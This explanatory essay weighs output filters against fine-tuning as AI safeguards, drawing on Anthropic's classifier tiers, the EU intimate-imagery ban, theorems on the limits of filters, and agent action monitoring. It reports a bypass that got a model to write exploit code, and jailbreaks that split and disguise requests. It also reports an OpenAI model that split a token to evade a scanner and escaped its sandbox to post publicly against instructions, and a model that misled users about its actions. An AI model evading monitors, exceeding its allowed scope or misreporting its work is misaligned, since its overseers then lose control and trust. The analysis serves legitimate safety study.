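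The filters are classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which here means using Claude's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, the system passes it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Anthropic said this happens in less than 5% of sessions on average. In the other sessions, it considered Fable 5's performance effectively the same as Mythos 5's.

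If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of a fallback, and 5% of sessions had at least one fallback, about 0.26% of requests would trigger one. Biologists would have encountered fallbacks far more often than this average suggests, because Anthropic had set the filters to catch most requests related to biology and chemistry.

Anthropic trained Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests, in addition to using filters. The company's automated assessment of Mythos 5 found little misaligned behaviour, such as deception or cooperation with misuse, at a level similar to that of Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected much the same of Fable 5 because the two share the same underlying model.

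The filters mainly restrict misuse of a capability, which differs from partial misalignment in the strict sense. Whether an accurate description of a software flaw does harm depends on who receives it, so Anthropic relaxed the filters for customers it had vetted. A watermark filter would never need such an exception. However, the means of control are the same for misuse and partial misalignment.

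At launch, Fable 5 also had safeguards that users could not see. Anthropic said they were meant to restrict the use of Claude for developing competing models (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less effectively, because the system would alter the prompt, steer the model's internal activity or apply a small amount of extra fine-tuning. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

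An operator who controls the whole service can thus apply even a change in the weights to selected requests. If the operator hides this, a user with a harmless request would get a worse answer without knowing why, and so would have no reason to complain or try another model.

### The bypass and the suspension

Before the launch, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a prompt that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and had found none. The UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic warned that it was probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely.

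On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's filters. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in, so it suspended both models for everyone. An operator can apply different settings to different groups of users only if it can tell which group each user belongs to.

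The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a retrained classifier. Anthropic had trained the classifier in less than three weeks and reported that it blocked the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not publish a figure for the increase.

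The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence about any other, and it doesn't show how often a persistent user would succeed. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance, 100 attempts would produce at least one success 63% of the time. The real chance is probably lower, because a filter that blocks a technique once will usually block it again. Anthropic added that any information that got through would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic also keeps the traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that span many requests.

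Anthropic regards the bypass as minor. In its own tests, less capable models such as Opus 4.8 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. It also reported that researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and thought both extremely strong. Anthropic had an interest in concluding that the bypass was minor, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison with weaker models.

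The episode also showed that there was no agreement on how quickly a developer should respond to a bypass. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a bypass by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. For the most severe class, Anthropic proposed to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity.

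### Safety margins

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic says the Amazon technique worked only on requests within this margin.

A simple model shows how a margin protects against jailbreaks. Suppose a judge scores requests, and the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. The system blocks every request that scores above a threshold, and a jailbreak lowers a harmful request's score by 1.5.

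| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmful requests missed with the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 16% | 69% |
| 1 | 16% | 2.3% | 31% |
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 6.7% |

At a threshold of 0, the jailbreak rarely works, but the system blocks half of all harmless requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, more than 99% of the requests blocked at a threshold of 1 are harmless.

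To reduce both kinds of error at once, the operator needs a judge that is better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, and building one takes longer than a day.

### How Anthropic relaxed the filters

Anthropic spent several weeks improving its biology classifier. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on them, used them to produce new training data, and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) reported that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests.

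Most everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology should now reach Fable 5. The system still redirects questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, but now sends them to the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic said it accepted a broad filter at launch because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

The 85% could come from a more accurate classifier, a looser standard, or both. Determining which would require knowing what share of harmful requests each version missed, and Anthropic's announcement did not give those figures. It said only that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful content and research that could be used for both good and harm.

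In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are again one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* estimated that the cybersecurity filters would intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Part of this reduction comes from a rule change that lets users ask Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities. The Amazon researchers had needed a bypass to get Fable 5 to do that in June. The filters still redirect requests to write exploits or carry out penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system).

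The same announcement described the biology figure more narrowly, as an 85% drop in how often the filters are triggered by harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. This differs from the drop in all biology-related fallbacks, because research questions still trigger the filter.

Two versions of one model also give a rough idea of how much the filters reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic noted that its safeguards had probably lowered Fable 5.1's results, because Opus models completed most of the tasks on which the filters intervened. The gap would presumably be smaller on work unrelated to security.

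Professionals who need the blocked capabilities can apply to a verification programme for either cybersecurity or the life sciences. Members of the life sciences programme use Mythos 5.1 with filters designed for professional research, and all its other safeguards stay on. At release, only a set of American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic, in coordination with the US government, decides who else may join, so a researcher outside these programmes can't have the filter relaxed, even for harmless work.

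### Openly released weights

Anthropic could make all these changes because it kept the weights. Some developers publish theirs, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. Whoever runs it decides whether to use a filter and where to set the threshold. The developer can offer a better filter later but can't make anyone install it, and can't suspend copies already downloaded.

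Every copy of a model includes any correction made to its weights, so the correction protects even users who take no precautions. However, further training can weaken it, even when the training data is about a different subject from the correction, as Betley and colleagues found in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. OpenAI had not published GPT-4o's weights, so developers who keep a model's weights private but let customers fine-tune it face the same problem.

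Some corrections fail even without further training. Lu and colleagues tested concept erasure in 2025 and could often bring the erased concept back, except with the methods that changed the model most thoroughly. Shi and colleagues' 2026 results support the same conclusion, though less clearly.

A correction in the weights can work well for people who use an openly released model without modifying it, but a determined user can often undo the correction. How much this matters depends on whether anyone wants the bad outputs. Hardly anyone would bother to restore watermarks to pictures of churches, so a correction for that fault needs little resistance to tampering. A ban on sexual images of real people needs a great deal of resistance because some users want those images.

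Removing unwanted material from the training data may be a longer-lasting correction, since a model that never learned a concept has nothing to recover. Even then, someone with the weights can teach it the concept from new examples.

Others can sometimes escape the filters even when the weights are private. A competitor that distils a model can release the copied abilities without any safeguards, which is one reason Anthropic uses classifiers to look for distillation.

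### The EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery

Developers who sell image generators in the European Union now have a legal duty to prevent certain outputs. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, to ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material and systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

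A provider, meaning a company that puts an AI system on the market or into service, breaks the ban if it intends the system to produce such material. It also breaks the ban if both of these conditions hold:

- The material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design, and users can obtain it without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that result reliably and to correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

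A deployer, someone who uses a system under their own authority, breaks the ban only by using the system for the purpose of making such material, so accidental outputs do not violate it.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

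The law allows measures in the model and at the output, and favours neither. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, give examples of both without ranking them: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, prompt checks, content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, taking foreseeable misuse into account. The test therefore applies to the behaviour of the whole system, and a provider could in principle pass it with a good enough filter.

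Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the EU ban on AI nudification apps, described it as stopping such images "at source", according to TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. He contrasted this with remedies that victims can seek only after finding an image online. A filter that blocks an image before anyone receives it also meets that aim.

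The same image can be lawful or unlawful depending on whether the person in it consented, and a judge that looks only at the image cannot tell. A provider whose system isn't meant for intimate imagery can avoid this problem by blocking all realistic intimate images of identifiable people as a safety margin. If the system is meant for such imagery, the recitals call for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent.

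How a developer releases a model affects which safeguards are practical. A company that runs its own image service can filter every picture and retrain the filter when someone reports a way around it. A developer that publishes weights can include a filter, but users may leave it out. The regulation does not specify whether leaving out a filter is a "significant technical modification". If it isn't, a separate filter would probably be inadequate for an open release, and the developer would need safeguards in the weights. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

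Campaigners disagreed about how far the ban should reach into open releases. In April 2026, before the ban was adopted, AlgorithmWatch (2026), an organisation that studies the social effects of automated systems, argued that providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when others misuse or jailbreak their systems. It was especially concerned about open-source developers. The final law partly reflects this view. Providers stay within the law if they have reasonable and adequate safeguards, and any later correction has to be reasonable given how they released the system. The recitals give open-source releases as an example.

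For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, including 46 women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Eight of the women appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. For 22 members, the sites had pages with links to AI generation tools beside the politician's biography or portrait. Shultz and colleagues asked the EU to extend the rules to such pages and to the misuse of open-weight models.

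Under the final text, a deployer who removes the safeguards from an open model to make these images breaks the ban, even if the original developer complied. Authorities still have to find that deployer, and Shultz and colleagues observe that most of the harm occurs on small websites, often based outside the EU.

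## When filtering is enough

Yoon and colleagues base their method on the argument that training from scratch or fine-tuning is unnecessary if a model already produces good images some of the time, because the operator only has to stop the bad ones. Training a large diffusion model from scratch can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the fine-tuning methods they cite needed between 1,000 and 27,000 examples. Filtering works for watermarks, but only because watermarks also meet several conditions that the argument leaves out.

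In full, the argument that filtering is enough has six premises:

1. The model often produces good outputs on every prompt that matters.
2. The fault shows in a single output.
3. An affordable judge detects the fault, even when users seek bad outputs.
4. A rejected output does no harm.
5. The operator keeps the filter in place.
6. The remaining failure rate is tolerable.

If all six are true, the operator doesn't need to change the weights. If any one is false, filtering alone probably won't be enough, although fine-tuning doesn't always help either.

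### Frequent good outputs

The more draws the operator allows per request, the less often the model needs to produce a good output. Suppose the judge is perfect and the operator wants to deliver a good output on 99% of requests. At least 37% of the model's outputs must be good if the limit is ten draws, but 4.5% is enough if the limit is 100.

Whether filtering is enough depends on the prompts for which the operator should give the user a real answer. A request for bomb-making instructions isn't one of them, because a fixed refusal is a good response and the system can provide it without the model.

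An operator can test only a small share of the prompts that users will send. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a harmful request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A model that does well on the tested wording may therefore do much worse on another.

However, even a large increase in the bad rate can leave most outputs good. If rewording a prompt raises the rate from 0.001% to 1%, 99% of the answers are still good. More bad answers will get past the filter, but the system can still easily find a good one. When a prompt has few good outputs, the system keeps reaching its draw limit, so the operator can spot such prompts during use and send those requests to a fallback.

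This is manageable when such prompts are rare, but they are the normal case for a language model that has only been through pre-training. Putting a few sample questions and answers before the user's question can help without any training, but it makes every prompt longer and may not be enough.

### Faults that show in one output

A single portrait can't show skewed proportions, such as surgeons who are nearly all men, and a service that gives each user one portrait has no batch to check for them.

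The service could instead choose at random, before each request, whether the portrait should show a man or a woman, and redraw until it matches. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew 8% of surgeons as women. For half the portraits to show women, the service would need an average of 12.5 draws for each woman and 1.1 for each man, or 6.8 overall. Three other models drew no women in 500 portraits, which suggests a share below 0.6%, so each woman would take more than 160 draws on average.

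The number of draws needed rises quickly when the operator wants to correct several proportions at once. If three independent features each appeared in 8% of portraits, a portrait with all three would take about 2,000 draws. Someone would also have to list every proportion in advance. Fine-tuning on a balanced set of pictures can shift the proportions without adding to the computation needed for each picture, so it is usually the better correction for this fault.

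Users can also spread a fault across outputs on purpose, for example by splitting a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts and asking them in separate conversations. Fine-tuning is no better than filtering here, because the model processes only one conversation at a time. The operator has to look for patterns across each user's conversations.

### Theorems on the limits of filters

The most general objection to filtering is mathematical. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that there are language models for which no efficient filter works. Their main theorem is about filters that read only the prompt, and it rests on these assumptions:

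- The filter's developers can query the model while training the filter, but the filter lacks full access to the model's weights and runs much faster than the model.
- There are many different innocent prompts, and the filter must accept nearly all of them.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that someone can seal quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computing.

Under these assumptions, there is a model for which an attacker can write prompts that lead to harmful answers but that the filter cannot distinguish from innocent ones. If the model cooperates with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key, similar results hold even for filters with much more computing power. Ball and colleagues also prove a version of the result for filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them.

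An output filter sees both the prompt and the answer, so it has more information than a filter that sees only the prompt. Ball and colleagues let the output filter run longer than the model, provided it can't break the cryptography behind their proof. They assume that neither the model nor the filter can consult the true standard of harm during use. They prove that for every language model, there is a second model of similar speed whose answers are harmful by some standard, but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers.

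Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters cannot make an AI system safe and that judgment has to be part of the system itself.

This conclusion is broader than the theorems support. They show that such models and harms exist, and in the output theorem both the model and the standard of harm are chosen for the proof. They do not show that a given harm, such as a watermark or a recipe for a nerve agent, is undetectable. Ball and colleagues grant that the model in their main theorem may behave in a contrived way, and that output filters are "trivial to construct" when it is easy to tell whether an output is harmful.

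They reply that attacks that look contrived in theory often happen later in practice. In 2016, for example, thieves took more than $60 million from smart contracts, programs that manage cryptocurrency, by exploiting a weakness that experts had regarded as a theoretical edge case. That is a good reason to be cautious with a model that might be hiding information in its answers, but it matters much less for the church model, whose watermarks are an accident of its training data.

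The output theorem is also relevant when people themselves would struggle to judge the harm. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients to cut costs. But reinforcement learning from human feedback also relies on a judge, so the theorem is a weak argument for replacing a filter with fine-tuning.

The prompt theorem also assumes a filter that works from outside the model, but a company that runs its own model can use a judge, such as Anthropic's linear probe, that reads the model's internal activations.

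### Users who look for the judge's mistakes

In practice, people may keep trying prompts until one gets past the judge. Anthropic's tests with questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons suggest that a judge that needs little compute can make this very hard. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version of the system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues developed, and found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to discover. Nobody found a technique that got the model to answer all eight test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

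Attackers who disguise a request also get less accurate answers. Two techniques that broke up the question and disguised the answer reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. However, the gap between those two results suggests that a better disguise could preserve more of the model's ability.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that no defence is perfectly robust. Experts working outside the paid testing programme found universal jailbreaks for one of the earlier two-stage systems, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

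For harms this serious, it makes sense to train the model to refuse as well, so that an attacker has to get past both the model and the judge. If each independently stopped 99% of attacks, only one in 10,000 would succeed. The real benefit is probably smaller, since a disguise that hides a request's purpose from the judge may also hide it from the model. In Anthropic's 2025 test, safety training alone stopped few of the jailbreaks, so the classifiers provided most of the protection.

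### Actions that take effect immediately

When a filter rejects a church picture, the only effect is that the user waits a little longer. A software agent, by contrast, uses a language model to carry out a task one action at a time, such as running a command or sending a message, and chooses each action after seeing the result of the last. Its complete output is the whole series of actions, and each one takes effect before the next begins, so a filter that judges only complete outputs may reject one after the agent has already deleted files.

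An operator can filter an agent's actions by checking each one before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that checks every action for potentially destructive steps, such as mass deletion of files. Anthropic also keeps a log of incidents in which its agents went beyond what the user intended. One agent deleted remote copies of code after misreading an instruction, and another tried to alter the structure of a live database. A filter that compared each proposed action with the user's instruction could have caught either mistake in time.

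But a long task gives the agent many chances to go wrong. If each step independently has a 1% chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad step in 100 is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A judge that catches 95% of bad steps reduces this to 4.9%. Over 1,000 steps, the chance is 39% even with the judge. False alarms also accumulate. A judge that wrongly stops 1% of good steps will interrupt about 63% of 100-step tasks at least once.

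Real mistakes probably cluster, because an agent that has misunderstood its task will make several related errors. If all the bad steps came from 5% of tasks, and a fifth of the steps in each of those tasks were bad, the average would still be 1%, but the other 95% of tasks would have none. The affected tasks could be worse, though, because the errors might build on one another.

### OpenAI's long-running model

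Some faults are visible only across several actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model tried to retrieve private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them only when the program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole token. OpenAI notes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the outcome.

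In another test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit on GitHub, a public website. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and then posted its method publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it.

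OpenAI paused internal access to the model, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model further, partly to make it better at remembering instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reads all the actions so far in a session and can pause the session until the user has looked at it.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones low in severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before running. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the first several weeks. It did not publish a catch rate or separate the effect of the training from that of the monitor.

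Even a simple rule can use information about earlier actions. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) applied several approval rules to recorded agent runs, including 29 in which they could link a successful attack to a particular action. A rule that only distinguished reading from writing would have required approval for that action in 18 of the 29 runs. A rule that also checked whether the agent had already read data and could now send it outside would have required approval in all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the second rule raised approval requests only from 1,895 to 1,904.

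All 11 additional catches came from treating web page retrieval as a possible way to leak data. The agents did not run again under the new rule, so the result doesn't show what they would have done after a refusal.

### Undoing and delaying actions

A late rejection would do little harm if the system could undo the action. Waghmare and Sufi give three requirements for restoring the earlier state exactly:

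- The system has a full record of that state.
- It already has the authority to write the state back without anyone's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

The NanoGPT submission failed the last requirement, and no backup could have helped. Restoring a backup can also do damage, for example by erasing a colleague's later work on the same file.

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use and put 115 in the least reversible class. These labels are only drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with help from an AI system, and the review matched the draft labels for 75 tools and rated 67 as less reversible than the drafts had.

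Undoing an action also takes preparation. Deleting a database destroys the information needed to rebuild it, so in *CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, each tool saves that information before it acts. Payments and external emails can't be reversed, so the system delays them until agents earlier in its ordering have committed their work. Such precautions seem uncommon. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and says undoing external effects is rarer still.

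For some tasks, holding back an agent's actions until they have been reviewed can make rejection harmless. A programming agent can work on a copy of the code, and a judge can review the finished change before it reaches the real version. Rejecting the change then wastes only computing, as rejecting a generated picture does. The copy has to be sealed off, though, and OpenAI's model got out of its sandbox within an hour. Actions can't be held back when the task depends on other people's responses, as in negotiating with a supplier by email.

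### Keeping the filter in place

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't make anyone use a filter. Even an operator that keeps the weights private may leave some outputs unfiltered, for instance if the judge breaks down or a new product calls the model directly.

When some outputs skip the filter, the harm depends on the model's bad rate without it. If 0.1% of outputs skipped the filter, the church model would deliver one extra watermarked picture in about 9,000, and a model with a bad rate of 90% would deliver one extra bad output in about 1,100. The operator can set the system to withhold everything when the judge doesn't respond, but this doesn't help if a product never calls the judge, whereas a correction in the weights applies however the model is accessed.

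The operator also has a financial reason to loosen a filter, since it costs money to run and blocks some legitimate requests. Legal duties, such as the EU's ban on AI-generated intimate imagery, give the operator a reason to keep it strict. If a service has one owner and the model's fault is mild, it is usually safe to assume that the filter will stay in place.

### Showing that failures are rare enough

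Whether a failure rate is tolerable depends on the harm each failure does. At the church model's 0.76% bad rate with guidance, a service delivering 10,000 pictures a day would send out about 76 with watermarks, and the customers could ask for replacements.

For serious harms, the operator may need a rate of one in a million, which is very hard to demonstrate. The 3/n limit for n outputs without a failure follows from the probability of that result, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the outputs are independent and the true failure rate is p. Setting this probability to 5% gives the upper limit on p at 95% confidence:

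(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million judged outputs with no failures. At ten seconds each, checking them would take one person more than four years of full-time work. With a single failure, the number needed would be about 4.7 million.

An automatic judge could check the outputs, but it has to be different from the filter, because the filter has already accepted every output being checked. If the second judge misses half of the bad outputs, the test needs twice as many outputs.

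A filter's operator can also measure the model and the judge separately. If the system refuses whenever the judge rejects an output, its failure rate is the model's bad rate multiplied by the judge's miss rate. A bad rate of 1% and a miss rate of 0.01% give one failure in a million. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.01% requires testing the judge on about 30,000 bad outputs and having it catch them all. At a bad rate of 1%, collecting that many takes three million draws from the model, so separate measurement reduces the number of draws only if the bad outputs come from another source. Those outputs may be easier to catch than the ones the model produces in ordinary use.

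Angell and colleagues found a more efficient way to estimate the bad rate on a given prompt. They add a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity that makes harmful answers more common, and then sample from this altered model. To correct for the change, they weight each harmful answer x by

p(x) / u(x)

where p(x) is its probability under the original model and u(x) its probability under the altered one. An answer that the altered model gives 1,000 times as often therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure. Averaging these weights over all the samples, with harmless answers counting as zero, gives the original model's bad rate. The altered model has to be able to produce every answer that the original can.

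This method, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. If the reduction were the same at one in a million, a test equivalent to three million ordinary samples would still take 150,000 to 300,000 samples for a single prompt.

A large service receives millions of different prompts. If prompt i has a probability pᵢ of producing a bad output, the chance of at least one bad output across n prompts is

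1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output is 63%. In practice, a few prompts often account for most of the risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability for each prompt in a small test set and uses the ten highest to predict how high the probabilities will go in a much larger set. In forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

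The forecasts are useful for planning, but they are not proof. They assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the real ones, and Jones and colleagues tested attackers who, unlike real ones, did not adapt to the model's answers.

Showing that a fine-tuned model has a given failure rate takes just as many outputs as showing it for a filtered model, so the difficulty of testing is no reason to prefer fine-tuning to a filter. When nobody can show that failures are rare enough, the operator can add more safeguards, limit the harm one failure can do, or not offer the service.

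### Six cases

The table applies the premises to six typical cases.

| Case | Premise that fails or is in doubt | Correction needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked images | None | Filtering | Most pictures are clean, a judge can see the lettering, and a missed watermark does little harm. |
| Raw language model used as an assistant | Good outputs are frequent | Fine-tuning | The model seldom gives a direct, useful answer, so a filter would reject nearly everything. |
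| Weapons-related questions | The judge detects the fault; remaining failures are tolerable | Both | Some users will search for the judge's mistakes, and one success could do great harm. |
| Skewed proportions across images | The fault shows in a single output | Fine-tuning | Each picture is acceptable, and redrawing to meet a quota becomes expensive when the missing kind is rare. |
| Openly released weights | The operator keeps the filter in place | Fine-tuning | Whoever runs the model can leave out the filter. |
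| Software agent | Rejection does no harm; the fault shows in a single output | Both | Actions take effect before anyone can judge the whole task, and a fault may lie in their sequence. |

Once fine-tuning has taught a raw language model to answer questions, good answers are common, and a filter may be enough to handle the remaining faults. Training the model again for each one would risk further losses of ability and variety.

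The table's answer for openly released weights applies when some users want the bad outputs. If nobody wants them, as with watermarked outputs, a filter supplied with the model may be enough. A developer that can't accept the risk that users will undo the fine-tuning has to keep the weights private.

A software agent needs training because a filter that keeps blocking its actions may prevent it from finishing the task or lead it to look for a way around the filter. But training an agent to respect limits can make it give up too easily. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it misled users about its actions and exceeded the scope of its tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had regressed in both areas and described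 a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness when a task becomes difficult. A filter can catch some actions that exceed the task's scope, but a more persistent agent will also make more attempts to get past it.
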